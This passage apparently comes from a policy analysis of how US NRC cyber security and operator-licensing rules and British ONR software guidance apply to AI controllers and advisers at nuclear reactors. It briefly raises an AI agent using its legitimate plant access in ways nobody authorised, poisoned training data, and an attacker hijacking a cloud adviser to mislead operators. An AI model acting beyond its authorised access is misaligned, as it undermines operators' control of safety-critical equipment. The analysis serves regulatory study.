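The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attacks, up to the design basis threat (the level of attack that the NRC expects a plant to withstand). The licensee first goes through its digital systems and looks for those associated with:

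- safety-related functions and others important to safety
- security functions
- emergency preparedness, including communications with people off site
- support systems whose compromise would harm any of these functions

The licensee then identifies the devices that need protection, which NRC guidance calls critical digital assets. A computer that unlocks doors inside the plant is one, because an intruder could use it to defeat the physical security. A visitor centre display doesn't qualify as long as it has no connection to anything important. The licensee makes these judgements itself and does not have to send the NRC its analysis, although inspectors may ask to see it.

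In October 2010 the Commission extended the rule to "balance of plant" equipment that has a bearing on radiological safety, according to Mondaq's *NRC Issues Guidance Update To Cybersecurity Programs For Nuclear Power Reactors*, a law firm's commentary. The balance of plant is the equipment outside the reactor's own systems, such as the turbine and generator.

This decision affects Case B, the AI controller for feedwater or power level. The controller is not safety-related, but tampering with it could upset the reactor, so it would almost certainly be a critical digital asset. Case A, the learned model that trips the reactor, is definitely one.

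### Levels, controls and upkeep

Next, the licensee groups its systems into security levels. A plant might put the protection system at the top level, engineering computers lower down and office computers below those, with the internet outside the levels. The licensee then restricts the data paths between levels, so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't use it to reach the reactor. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) also groups systems this way for a newer type of reactor, with security zones graded by the importance of their systems' functions.

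Section 73.54 leaves the details of this arrangement to a cyber security plan, which each licensee writes and the NRC approves. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 and the industry's NEI 08-09 both offer templates. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants used the industry template. NRC inspectors check that each plant follows its approved plan.

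Both guides list 147 security controls, some technical and others operational or managerial. A technical control might limit who can log in to a device, while an operational one might govern the use of portable drives. A plant with 500 critical digital assets would have 73,500 combinations to assess if it considered every control for every asset. NEI later produced another guide, NEI 13-10, which streamlined the process for many assets.

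The licensee must also keep the defences working, train its staff, prepare to detect and recover from attacks, and review the programme periodically. Before modifying a protected asset, it must evaluate whether the change would weaken the protection.

Inspectors can sample only a small part of this. Two NRC inspectors spend about 35 hours each at a plant. Since the start of 2026, one contractor has supported them instead of two. The agency completed two rounds of inspections between 2022 and 2025 and found hundreds of deficiencies. Even 200 would average nearly two per inspection, but the total doesn't show how serious they were. The Inspector General judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust but warned that unclear guidance led to inconsistent interpretations. It also found that eight of the NRC's 24 qualified cyber inspectors had less than a year's experience.

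In 2026 the NRC lengthened the interval between inspections from two years to three, which cuts annual inspections from 27 to 19. A weakness that a licensee doesn't notice may therefore last longer.

### One-way links

Engineers and managers outside the protected levels still need plant data. A firewall can let the data out and block incoming traffic, but someone can change its software settings by mistake or on purpose. A data diode enforces one-way flow in hardware. In a common optical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a detector, so nothing can travel back. *Building a Resilient World*, from the International Society of Automation, points out that nobody can reprogram such a device to carry data both ways.

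Section 73.54 doesn't mention one-way links. *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, by the security equipment vendor OPSWAT, describes them as Regulatory Guide 5.71's preferred method for monitoring safety systems from outside networks. The Inspector General's audit confirms the broader point that plants isolate these assets from outside networks, including the internet.

Under a plan that relies on one-way links, an AI model in a cloud data centre could therefore receive readings from the plant but would have no permitted path to send a command back. That rules out a cloud-hosted version of Case A or B. Because the rule sets an objective and doesn't ban particular technologies, a licensee could propose a two-way connection, but it would have to show that an intruder couldn't use the connection to reach the plant.

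A one-way link also limits how an AI agent can investigate a problem. Agents usually request information, read the result and then decide what to request next. An agent outside the plant could search the data that had already come through the link, but it couldn't request an extra reading from a plant computer, run a test on it or have data lost in transit sent again.

### Software inside the boundary and advice from outside

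A one-way link does not stop the licensee from installing a model inside the protected levels. The model in Case B would have to run there, close to the valves it controls. Staff would carry it in as a file, so the controls on portable drives and software changes would apply.

Those controls suit ordinary software better than learned models. A digital signature can show that the file is exactly the one the supplier sent, but not whether someone tampered with the supplier's training data, and examining the weights would not reveal the tampering. Updates are also difficult, because new weights modify a protected asset and the licensee must evaluate the change before making it. A controller that retrained itself every night would need an evaluation every night, unless the licensee could justify a single evaluation for the whole learning process.

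The rule also concerns attacks, not mistakes. If the controller in Case B closes a valve because it has misjudged the plant, the other safety rules apply. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an AI agent that used its legitimate access in a way nobody had authorised. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cyber security event notifications* (section 73.77) requires a plant to notify the NRC within four hours of discovering a suspected or actual attack by "personnel with physical or electronic access" to protected systems. An AI agent isn't personnel, and whoever applied the rule would have to decide whether its action was an attack.

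People can also carry information across the boundary. If the adviser in Case C runs in the cloud, an operator might read its suggestion on an office computer and then close a valve by hand. The AI would then have influenced the reactor even though no data had flowed into the plant's control systems. An attacker who took over the adviser could try to mislead the operator without breaching any protected system.

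The rule covers support systems whose compromise would harm a safety function, so the licensee might have to treat the adviser as one. It would then have to protect a model running on another company's computers, which would be difficult. Hosting the adviser inside the plant might be easier. If the licensee had operators check all advice against independent instruments, it could argue that the rule did not cover the adviser, but only for as long as they kept checking.

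### The industry's attempt to narrow the rule

NEI petitioned the NRC in June 2014 to apply the rule to far fewer systems. It wanted the rule to protect only equipment needed to prevent damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel, and equipment whose failure would trip the reactor. This narrower rule would still have covered Case A and a feedwater controller whose failure could cause a trip. It would probably have excluded many emergency communication systems and an adviser like Case C.

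NEI argued that plants were having to protect hundreds or thousands of devices, most of which could not directly cause a radioactive release even if an attacker took them over. It said this took time and money away from protecting the devices that matter most. It also objected that the NRC had added the broad wording to the final 2009 rule without giving the public a chance to comment on it.

The NRC denied the petition on 10 August 2021, more than seven years after receiving it. It said the final wording was a logical development of the 2006 proposal, which had already covered computers whose compromise would affect safety, security or emergency preparedness. The agency said it had deliberately included systems that could contribute to sabotage indirectly, to leave attackers fewer routes, and emergency systems because they limit the harm if sabotage succeeds.

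The argument about indirect routes is convincing for connected systems, since an attacker may start with a minor computer and move on to others, but less so for an isolated device. The NRC answered that a licensee need not protect every device associated with a covered function, only those whose compromise could harm that function. The agency also accepted part of NEI's complaint. Its own 2019 assessment had found that the guidance on identifying critical digital assets needed revision, and the NRC thought better guidance could solve the problem without a new rule.

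### The proposal of June 2026

On 26 June 2026, the NRC returned to the subject in a much larger package of security changes, published in response to an executive order on reforming the agency. The NRC (2026) proposes to remove about 19% of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, to concentrate on safety and security instead of general good practice in computing. It would also let licensees take credit for good practices they already follow. If the percentage applies to the 147 controls that the Inspector General counted, about 28 would be removed.

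The immediate effect might be small because only one operating plant based its plan on that guide. The other 54 would not lose any controls unless they changed their plans. The draft guide would matter more to companies planning new reactors.

A second proposed change would end separate reporting of cyber events, so plants would report them only under the general rules for safety and security events. Section 73.77 currently gives plants one hour to report an attack that harmed a protected function, four hours for one that could have done so, and eight hours for signs that someone may be planning an attack. The NRC says in its notice that no licensee has ever filed a report under these provisions and that plants have used the general rules instead.

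The lack of reports doesn't show that there were no attacks, because section 73.77 already excuses a plant from filing separately if it reports the same event under the general safety rules. Ending the separate notices would remove some duplication, but near misses could become harder to track because plants would choose the reporting rule by the function affected. That choice is harder when an attack could have affected a function but did not.

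The third change would give new applicants a choice of cyber rule. Section 73.110, written for reactors licensed under Part 53, starts from the consequences of an attack. The NRC would offer it to new applicants under the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, as well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* differs from section 73.54 in several ways:

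| | Section 73.54 | Section 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| What the plant must protect | Systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness functions | Systems that prevent a release above the off-site dose limits in Part 53, or that physical security depends on |
| How much protection | High assurance of adequate protection | Reasonable assurance, with measures in proportion to the possible consequences |
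| Defensive strategy | Detect attacks, respond and recover | The same, and also delay attacks |
| Reviews | On the same schedule as the physical security programme | As often as the importance to safety justifies, by people independent of the programme |

The first difference could decide whether the rule covers a particular AI system. Suppose a small reactor cools itself without pumps or operators, and its designers show that even a failed trip could not cause a release above the dose limits. A learned model that decides when to trip the reactor would still be safety-related and need protection under section 73.54. But the licensee could argue that section 73.110 didn't cover the model, as long as physical security didn't depend on it. The conclusion would depend heavily on the designers' analysis, including whether they had considered an attacker who interferes with several systems at once.

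This comes close to what NEI asked for in 2014, though only for new reactors. Operating plants would stay under section 73.54, where "reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance". The NRC regards that as only a change of wording, because the Commission decided in 2016 that the two terms are functionally equivalent in security rules.

### Savings, objections and status

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. The package also covers guards, drug testing and spent fuel storage, so the estimate does not show how much the cyber changes alone would save. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in a press release that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). In a summary of the Nuclear Innovation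 Alliance's comment, McGuire supported the flexible framework as a responsible approach to security for advanced reactors.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes the package mainly over the risk of armed assaults. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argued that the package was meant to save owners money on security. He objected that plants could replace their own armed responders with local police, though the proposal would require the Commission's prior approval for this. None of these criticisms directly concerns the cyber changes.

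Lyman also criticised the NRC's recent elimination of its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. That office contained the Cyber Security Branch, which wrote the inspection guidance and set the training requirements for cyber inspectors, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. When rules leave more to a licensee's judgement, inspectors must be able to challenge that judgement, so the loss of experienced staff could matter more than the loss of 28 controls.

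Public comments closed on 27 July 2026. The new requirements would take effect 30 days after the NRC published a final rule, and licensees would have 180 days from publication to comply. The package was probably still a proposal in late October, because the NRC announced a different final rule on 22 October (Defense Daily, *NRC Finalizes DoE, Pentagon-Authorized Reactor Regulatory Path*) and called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" under the executive order (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). That rule covers reusing data from government reactor projects. Until a final security rule takes effect, section 73.54 and the separate cyber notices continue to apply to operating plants.

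## When a licensed person must operate the reactor

An AI controller could meet all the technical and security requirements and still be unlawful if it took over a job reserved for a person. At existing US reactors, only people the NRC has licensed may operate the controls, and some of them must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. Newer rules for advanced reactors relax much of this, but every plant operating under these rules still needs a licensed person responsible for it.

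### What only operators may do

The rules for existing plants are in section 50.54 of the federal code, paragraphs (i) to (m). There, "controls" means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. The mechanism that moves the control rods is a control, but a feedwater valve usually isn't, because it affects power only indirectly.

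The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021), a staff paper written to prepare new rules, sets out the main requirements:

- **Paragraph (i):** the company may not let anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, apart from limited exceptions such as training.
- **Paragraph (j):** people may manipulate other equipment that could affect reactivity or power only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.
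- **Paragraph (k):** a licensed operator must be at the controls at all times while the reactor operates.
- **Paragraph (l):** senior operators must direct the work of the other operators.
- **Paragraph (m):** each shift must have a minimum crew.

Under paragraph (m), a running reactor needs a senior operator in the control room and another licensed person at the controls. Two running reactors that share a control room therefore need at least three licensed people there. A table in the regulation sets the minimum for the whole shift.

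Senior operators also have legal authority beyond running equipment. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if that is immediately necessary to protect the public, but a senior operator must approve the departure first.

Software cannot fill these positions, even if it could pass the licensing examination. Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to license "individuals" as operators. The eCFR text of Part 55, which covers operator licensing, likewise defines performing an operator's functions to mean that an individual holds a position on the shift crew and is responsible for the duties of that position.

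### Why operators may use automatic controllers

Paragraph (i) restricts what unlicensed people may do, and an automatic controller is not a person. Reactors have long had automatic systems that move valves and control rods. Usually, an operator switches the controller to automatic, gives it a target, watches the result and takes over if necessary. The NRC staff describe the rule as allowing changes in power only when a licensed operator manipulates the controls or authorises the use of other equipment. An automatic controller is one of the tools the operator uses to change power.

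Paragraphs (k) and (m) require licensed people to be present whatever the software can do, so an AI could not run the reactor by itself on the grounds that it is not a person. The staff concluded that the existing rules, on their face, preclude an autonomous plant with no licensed operators.

Section 50.54 has no test for when a controller stops being the operator's tool and becomes a substitute for the operator, but its requirements suggest that it matters who chooses the power level. Suppose an operator sets the controller in Case B to hold the reactor at 90% power. The AI makes small rod movements to keep it there, and the operator can switch the AI off. This is much like conventional automatic control. If the AI instead decided that the reactor should run at 70% tonight and 100% tomorrow, it would be making the operator's decision, even if the rod movements were equally small.

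Consent also becomes less meaningful with a learned controller. A feedwater valve may move many times an hour, so the operator has to consent to the automatic mode as a whole. With a conventional controller, the operator knows roughly what the controller will do, for example that it will open the valve if the water level falls. A learned controller might respond to unusual readings in a way nobody on the shift expected. The limits on valve movement described earlier would reduce this problem, since the operator can understand them even if the model is opaque.

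### Letting the grid set the reactor's power

Load following means changing a plant's output to match electricity demand. The NRC staff say existing rules allow operators at a US plant to reduce power when the grid control centre asks, but do not allow the control centre to change the reactor's output directly.

The same software can therefore be lawful or unlawful to use, depending on where its instructions come from. It may carry out a power target of 80% that an operator enters, but not one that it receives automatically from the grid, because then no licensed person has decided to change the power.

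According to a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency report that the staff cite, France lets grid operators change reactor power directly, but a plant operator can refuse a request that would put the plant at risk. The French experience shows that direct load following can work at large reactors. However, those plants have conventional controls and operators, so it is weak evidence for an AI running a reactor with nobody there.

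Load following also differs from remote operation, in which a licensed operator controls the reactor from somewhere else. In direct load following, the person or program sending the signal may have no information about the reactor.

### Why the NRC reconsidered these rules

Some developers of microreactors, which typically produce no more than a few tens of megawatts of heat, have proposed plants with no licensed operators. A company can ask for an exemption from the minimum crew requirement, and the NRC judges such requests with the method in NUREG-1791. By 2021 the staff had used it only twice. The method relies heavily on tests of how people perform in a simulator, so it is poorly suited to a plant where people have little to do. It also does not cover a crew of zero.

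The staff found no autonomous power reactors to study, in the United States or abroad. The nearest example was SLOWPOKE-2, a research reactor at the Royal Military College of Canada, which is licensed to run unattended in automatic mode. It produces 20 kilowatts of heat, a thousandth of what a 20-megawatt microreactor would produce.

The paper ranks ways of making a reactor safe by how much they depend on people and machinery. The best are inherent characteristics, such as fuel and materials that slow the chain reaction as the reactor heats up. Passive features come next, which use gravity, natural circulation or stored energy and need no outside power. Automatic safety systems come third because they depend on equipment and power, and manual action by operators comes last.

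The staff also warned that automation can make people worse at the work it leaves them. Operators who mainly watch a screen may lose track of what the plant is doing, or lose the skill to control it by hand. They may trust the automation too much or too little, especially if it does not show what it is doing. A plant that keeps operators as a backup therefore has to give them enough practice and information to be useful.

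### What Part 53 changed

The NRC published Part 53, its optional rules for new commercial reactors, on 30 March 2026. They took effect on 29 April, according to the American Nuclear Society. Part 53 replaces the fixed minimum crew with a staffing plan that the company writes and the NRC approves.

The NRC licenses operators differently depending on whether the plant needs them in an accident. *Part 53* (eCFR, 2026) requires a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" to meet its safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation". Its safety features must also withstand credible human errors, and equipment failures must not create a need for manual operation. Any other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility".

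At an interaction-dependent plant, the NRC still licenses each operator individually. Applicants must pass an NRC-approved examination and have a medical examination, which they repeat every two years. A self-reliant plant uses generally licensed reactor operators instead. The regulation itself licenses anyone whose job may involve manipulating the controls, so they don't apply individually. The company trains and tests them under NRC-approved programmes and reports their names once a year. The NRC can suspend an individual's licence.

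Part 53 keeps the ban on unlicensed people manipulating the controls, but it changes the rule for other equipment that may affect reactivity. People may use this equipment "only while plant conditions are being monitored" by a licensed operator. The rule no longer mentions the operator's knowledge and consent.

Direct load following is now legal for these plants. The regulation permits it if "at least one of the following is immediately capable of refusing demands" that could challenge safe operation or that the condition of the equipment rules out:

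- an automatic protection system with "setpoints more conservative than those otherwise credited" for protecting the reactor
- "an automated control system"
- a licensed operator

The company needs only one of these, so no person has to be able to refuse a particular demand. Suppose meeting a grid demand would take a reactor from 60% to 100% power in two minutes, but the plant may rise by only 5 percentage points a minute. An automated control system could block the demand and raise the power over eight minutes instead. A protection system with a cautious limit might act only after the power had risen too far. If it acted by shutting the reactor down, the grid would lose the reactor's output just when more was needed.

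The load-following conditions do not require separate systems for refusing demands and carrying them out. A company could propose the AI in Case B for both jobs, and a single mistake might then lead it to accept and carry out a bad demand. The NRC could still object, because other parts of the regulation require defence in depth, but a simple independent limit on power and its rate of change would be much easier to justify.

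During load following, the rule that operators must monitor plant conditions while people use other equipment does not apply. Self-reliant plants must still have enough generally licensed operators to monitor their fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. Every plant must also give its licensed operators "the capability of immediately initiating a reactor shutdown from their location".

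That location may be off site. The NRC's *Part 53* page lists remote operation among the framework's main features and says the final rule removed an "onsite" limitation. A remote operator needs a secure way to send a shutdown command into the plant, which the one-way data links described earlier would block. A network fault or an attacker could cut the connection and prevent the operator from sending that command, so the company has to show what the reactor will do if that happens.

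### What Part 57 would add

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another optional framework, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) bases operator licensing on a dose limit. A plant that can stay within the limit without any operator action is "operator-independent" and can use generally licensed operators. If staying within the limit takes even one operator action, the plant is "operator-dependent" and needs individually licensed operators.

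The proposal distinguishes between three arrangements that people often describe as unattended operation:

| Arrangement | What it means in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | People outside the site boundary see plant data but do not control the reactor |
| Remote operation | People outside the site boundary command and control the reactor |
| Autonomous operation | The plant performs its operating and safety functions without human intervention, commands from outside or input from an active control system |

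The definition of autonomous operation is narrow. An AI that continually adjusts the reactor is an active control system, so a plant that depended on one would not seem to qualify. The definition is a much better fit for a reactor kept stable by its own physics than for one that replaces its operators with software. Applicants could propose their own definitions if their safety analysis justified them, so a developer might propose a broader one.

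The NRC expects some plants to have no staff on site. For example, the proposal would require companies to check their stock of certain more highly enriched fuel at these plants at least every six months. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* page, the agency would also rely on targeted inspections instead of keeping a full-time inspector at each plant. A problem that causes no alarm could therefore go unnoticed for longer than at a plant where people walk through every day.

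Part 57 would still require licensed operators, who would need to be able to shut the reactor down immediately. The staffing plan would be part of the plant's licence, so changing the plan would require a licence amendment. Part 57 would allow load following under conditions like those in Part 53.

Public comments closed on 15 June 2026. The executive order behind the proposal requires a final rule by 23 November 2026, but the NRC published the proposal more than two months after the order's deadline for it. No company can use Part 57 until a final version takes effect.

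The main differences between the three sets of rules are:

| | Existing plants, section 50.54 | Part 53 | Proposed Part 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for operators | Individual | Individual, or general at self-reliant plants | Individual, or general at operator-independent plants |
| Crew size | Fixed minimum, unless the NRC grants an exemption | Staffing plan approved by the NRC | Staffing plan approved by the NRC |
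| Operators' location | In the control room | On site or remote | On site or remote |
| Direct load following | Prohibited | Permitted with conditions | Permitted with conditions |

### Whether passive safety makes operators unnecessary

NEI argued in a 2019 paper, quoted by the NRC staff, that some microreactors would need neither a control room nor a way for operators to shut them down. The argument applies to reactors that stay safe without operators and that nobody can make unsafe by misusing the controls. An operator at such a plant has no accident to prevent and might only cause needless shutdowns. The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group that supports lighter rules for low-risk reactors, argues more broadly in *Part 57* that rules designed for large plants may add cost and delay without a matching gain in safety.

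This argument is strong for accidents that the designers have analysed correctly. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, and the staff paper calls limiting the hazard the most reliable way to ensure safety. But passive features can still fail if someone leaves a valve in the wrong position or a part deteriorates. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, also quoted in the paper, were confident about physical effects that limit the chain reaction but thought passive cooling could fail under some outside conditions. They made an exception for reactors so small that the surrounding air can always carry away the remaining heat.

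The strongest reason to keep a human operator is that some events will be unforeseen. In its proposal for Part 57, the NRC says it cannot predict every situation a plant might face. It would therefore let generally licensed operators approve emergency departures from the licence, even though it does not expect them to have any role in safety functions. Someone also has to notify the authorities, declare emergencies and decide whether faulty equipment is still fit for use.

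However, a person kept for rare emergencies may not handle them well. The NRC acknowledges that operators at some of these plants may go for very long periods without controlling the reactor by hand. Companies would have to keep them proficient, but operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse an event that nobody has anticipated.

Supervising many reactors at once would make this worse. Part 53 sets no fixed limit on how many reactors one person may watch, so the number depends on the staffing plan. Suppose one operator supervises 20 microreactors that run the same control software, and a grid disturbance upsets all of them. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the operator reaches the last one after nine and a half minutes. A staffing plan based on one reactor having trouble at a time would not account for this delay.

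The objections support keeping a responsible person and a dependable way to shut the reactor down, but they don't show that every microreactor needs a traditional crew on site. The details of the final rule will matter a great deal, and even the Breakthrough Institute warned that the rule's success could depend on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation.

### Case B at a large plant and at a microreactor

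At a large existing plant, the staffing rules allow Case B as an automatic controller under the authority of the operators, who would choose its target, watch the plant and be able to take over. The feedwater version requires the operators' knowledge and consent, while the version that moves control rods operates the controls themselves. The company could not let outside grid signals change the reactor's power directly through either version. It also could not leave the control room empty because the AI was running, or go below the minimum crew without an exemption, so the AI would have to pay for itself through better performance rather than lower staffing costs.

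At a microreactor licensed under Part 53, the same controller could follow grid demand without an operator approving each change, while a licensed person monitored the reactor from another location. If the plant were self-reliant, that person could hold a general licence.

To qualify as self-reliant, the plant would have to stay safe without human help if its equipment failed, including the AI controller. The designers would need to assume, for instance, that the AI turns the power-regulating drums the wrong way, as fast as the motors allow, and that nobody responds. The AI can have considerable freedom if the reactor's physics and separate protection systems keep the plant within its limits. If the plant needs an operator to correct the AI, it is interaction-dependent, and the NRC must license its operators individually.

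## How other countries' regulators limit software

Regulators outside the United States would have similar concerns about Case A, the learned model that shuts a reactor down, but would apply different tests. British inspectors limit how reliable a company may claim its software is. Britain, France and Finland have jointly insisted on keeping control systems separate from protection systems. The European Union also has a general AI law, which applies more clearly to power grids than to reactors.

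### Britain's limit on reliability claims

British nuclear law mostly sets goals. A company must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and show how it has done so in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors on how to judge these arguments. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that a company can justify claiming for any single computer-based safety system. This figure is guidance, and ONR may accept a stronger claim if software engineering improves.

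Most software gets much less credit. Unless the company makes a robust case, ONR generally limits the claim to about 3 failures in 10 demands. With a good case, the limit depends on the system's class, which normally follows from the importance of its function:

| Class | What the function does | Claim ONR initially accepts | Best claim, with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plays a principal role in safety | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
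| 2 | Makes a significant contribution to safety | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Contributes to safety in some other way | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The reactor in the earlier example needs one trip every two years, and its backup fails once in 1,000 demands, so the backup alone would miss a needed trip about once in 2,000 years. If Case A earned the best claim in the table, and the two systems failed independently, both would miss a trip about once in 20 million years. With the default claim, both would miss one about once in 6,700 years, a small improvement for an expensive model. Getting beyond the default is therefore a harder problem for Case A than the limit of 1 in 10,000.

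ONR also warns inspectors about companies that combine several small reliability claims. Three minor systems that each fail 3 times in 10 would fail together less than 3 times in 100 if they were independent, but shared software faults make independence hard to establish. ONR expects the combined claim for such systems to be no better than about 1 in 10, so a company could not justify a weaker protection system by combining modest claims for the AI controller in Case B and several other programs.

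### The two-part case

To justify a better claim, the company must make a two-part case. The first part, which ONR calls production excellence, shows that the developers followed good practice from specification to finished system, including tests by people who did not design it. In the second, independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably using different methods.

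Strong evidence in one part can reduce what ONR expects in the other, but both must be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the company must correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, re-examine how the developers came to make them, and repeat enough of the independent checks.

The company can support its claim with statistical testing. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, it needs about 46,000 tests without a failure. The tests must be a random sample of the demands the plant would meet, in proportion to how often they occur, and each must start with the system in an identical state. At 10 minutes a test, one test rig would take about 319 days.

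A developer could shorten this by using several rigs. The more serious problem for a learned model is that ONR expects the developer to correct any failure and retest the revised version. Correcting the model means retraining it, and the count would then probably have to restart at zero. The developer also needs a realistic mix of simulated accidents and a way to judge whether each answer is right. The method doesn't work at all for systems that run continuously, such as Case B.

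ONR commissioned the consultancy Adelard to research whether AI can meet these expectations. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) identifies difficulties with both parts of the case. Good practice in AI development is unsettled and changes quickly. Following it would provide less assurance than following good practice for conventional software, where each stage of development can expose mistakes from the one before. The independent checks are subject to the limits on testing described earlier, and the model's output may change abruptly between two tested inputs.

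Adelard concluded that companies are very unlikely to build enough confidence in an AI component itself, so the case has to rest mainly on the system around it. The company might show that the system can tolerate the AI's mistakes, or that other equipment prevents them from causing harm. This is the consultants' view, not ONR policy. Their argument is most convincing for large models. The small networks described earlier might support a stronger case because engineers can sometimes prove their properties.

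Adelard recommended developing methods for information, advice and limited control, such as operating a single actuator, before attempting full autonomy. Case A partly fits the description of limited control because it can only trip the reactor or not. Engineers can therefore easily list its two kinds of mistake, but they can't predict when it will make one. Adelard also expects an operator to be able to intervene, and a trip may happen too fast for that.

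### A backup without a computer

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, needed protection that would fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The British limit did not allow that figure for any computer-based system. The designers combined a primary protection system, typically credited with one failure in 1,000 demands, with a secondary one credited with one in 10,000. They justified multiplying the two figures by arguing that the secondary system was simple hardware and unlikely to fail on the same demands.

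Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects a simple hardware backup when a plant needs more reliability than a single computer-based system can provide. It regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question despite years of research. A company may propose two different computer systems as a special case, but it needs an independent assessment of everything that could make them fail together.

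This is stricter than the US policy on shared software faults, which allows the backup to be a computer too. Limerick's diverse system, which runs on the plant's non-safety control platform, would need that special justification in Britain. For Case A, keeping the existing trip system as the backup would satisfy ONR most easily if that system used relays.

### International software standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, publishes much of the technical detail that British inspectors use. IEC 61226 sorts instrumentation and control functions into categories A, B and C, from most to least important for safety. A reactor trip, for example, is in category A. ONR normally expects a class 1 system for category A, class 2 for B and class 3 for C.

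IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, from requirements to maintenance. IEC 62138 sets less strict requirements for software in categories B and C. IEC 62340 addresses common-cause failure, mainly by having designers divide protection between independent systems that detect an accident in different ways. For example, one system might trip on high pressure and another on low water level.

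ONR does not require companies to follow these standards, but a company that departs from them must justify doing so. The editions that ONR cites date from 2009 and 2010, long before anyone seriously proposed using a learned model for this work. A company that wanted to use one would have to explain how training data and weights can satisfy requirements written for code that people can read.

### The EPR control-system dispute

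The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor developed by French and German companies and sold by the French company Areva. In April 2009 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, raised a formal issue about the reactor's control systems. According to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*, HSE had four major concerns, the first of which was the complexity of the connections between important systems.

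The French and Finnish regulators had found similar problems, even though the EPR's design varied from country to country. The *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, which the French regulator ASN published on 2 November 2009, set out the objection that all three regulators shared. They found that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" because its control and safety systems were so closely interconnected, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009). Energy Daily quoted their reasoning that a safety system guards against failures of the control system, so the two should not fail together.

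The objection was awkward for Areva because construction was already under way in Finland, France and China. Areva and the French utility EDF modified the design offered to Britain, and HSE closed its issue. A wider group of regulators later expanded the statement into a common position, published by the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The common position also covers diversity, the quality of digital platforms and the classification of functions.

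The regulators' objection about independence was to how the systems were connected, so they did not need to find a particular software defect to raise it. A company could therefore face the same objection with Case B if the AI controller exchanged data with the protection system, however well the controller performed in tests.

### What regulators have said about AI

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and US regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, addressed to developers and companies as well as regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Topics include human factors, the design of the wider system, maintenance over its lifetime and records of safety evidence. The paper also covers managing AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of failure (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*). Case A would rank high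 on both autonomy and consequences.

The regulators stated that the principles are neither requirements nor guidance, so they give an applicant little to rely on. They suggest that the regulators have similar concerns, but are weaker evidence of a common standard. The Canadian regulator noted that AI's security problems are comparable to those of conventional software and sometimes more significant (CNSC, 2024).

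ONR has also tested its approach on real proposals through "regulatory sandboxing", in which regulators and companies work through a mock safety case. After a first pilot in 2023, regulators advised companies to assume that existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. Under that advice, a supplier could not transfer Case A to another plant based only on its earlier results.

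A second project ran for seven months, ending in March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of image recognition, neither of which controls a reactor. In the first, AI examines X-ray images of welds. A qualified radiographer would review every image with a serious defect but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. The target was to detect 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence, which matches the current industry standard.

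The second use was handling radioactive waste, including picking out particular items for sorting. The AI found about 80% of these items, whereas the existing manual process had put none in the wrong category. A separate radiation detector would check the items the AI identified. Automated sorting is attractive because it could be faster and cheaper, and the public body responsible for decommissioning estimated that it could save more than £400 million.

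ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with British regulation, but stressed that its findings came from limited information and were not a formal regulatory position. The findings are encouraging for AI in inspection and waste work but have little bearing on Case A. A system that detects 90% of defects misses one in 10, which is 1,000 times the lowest failure rate a company may claim for a class 1 system. The weld project also had few examples of serious defects to learn from, because manufacturers rarely produce them, and a reactor trip model would have even fewer real accidents to learn from.

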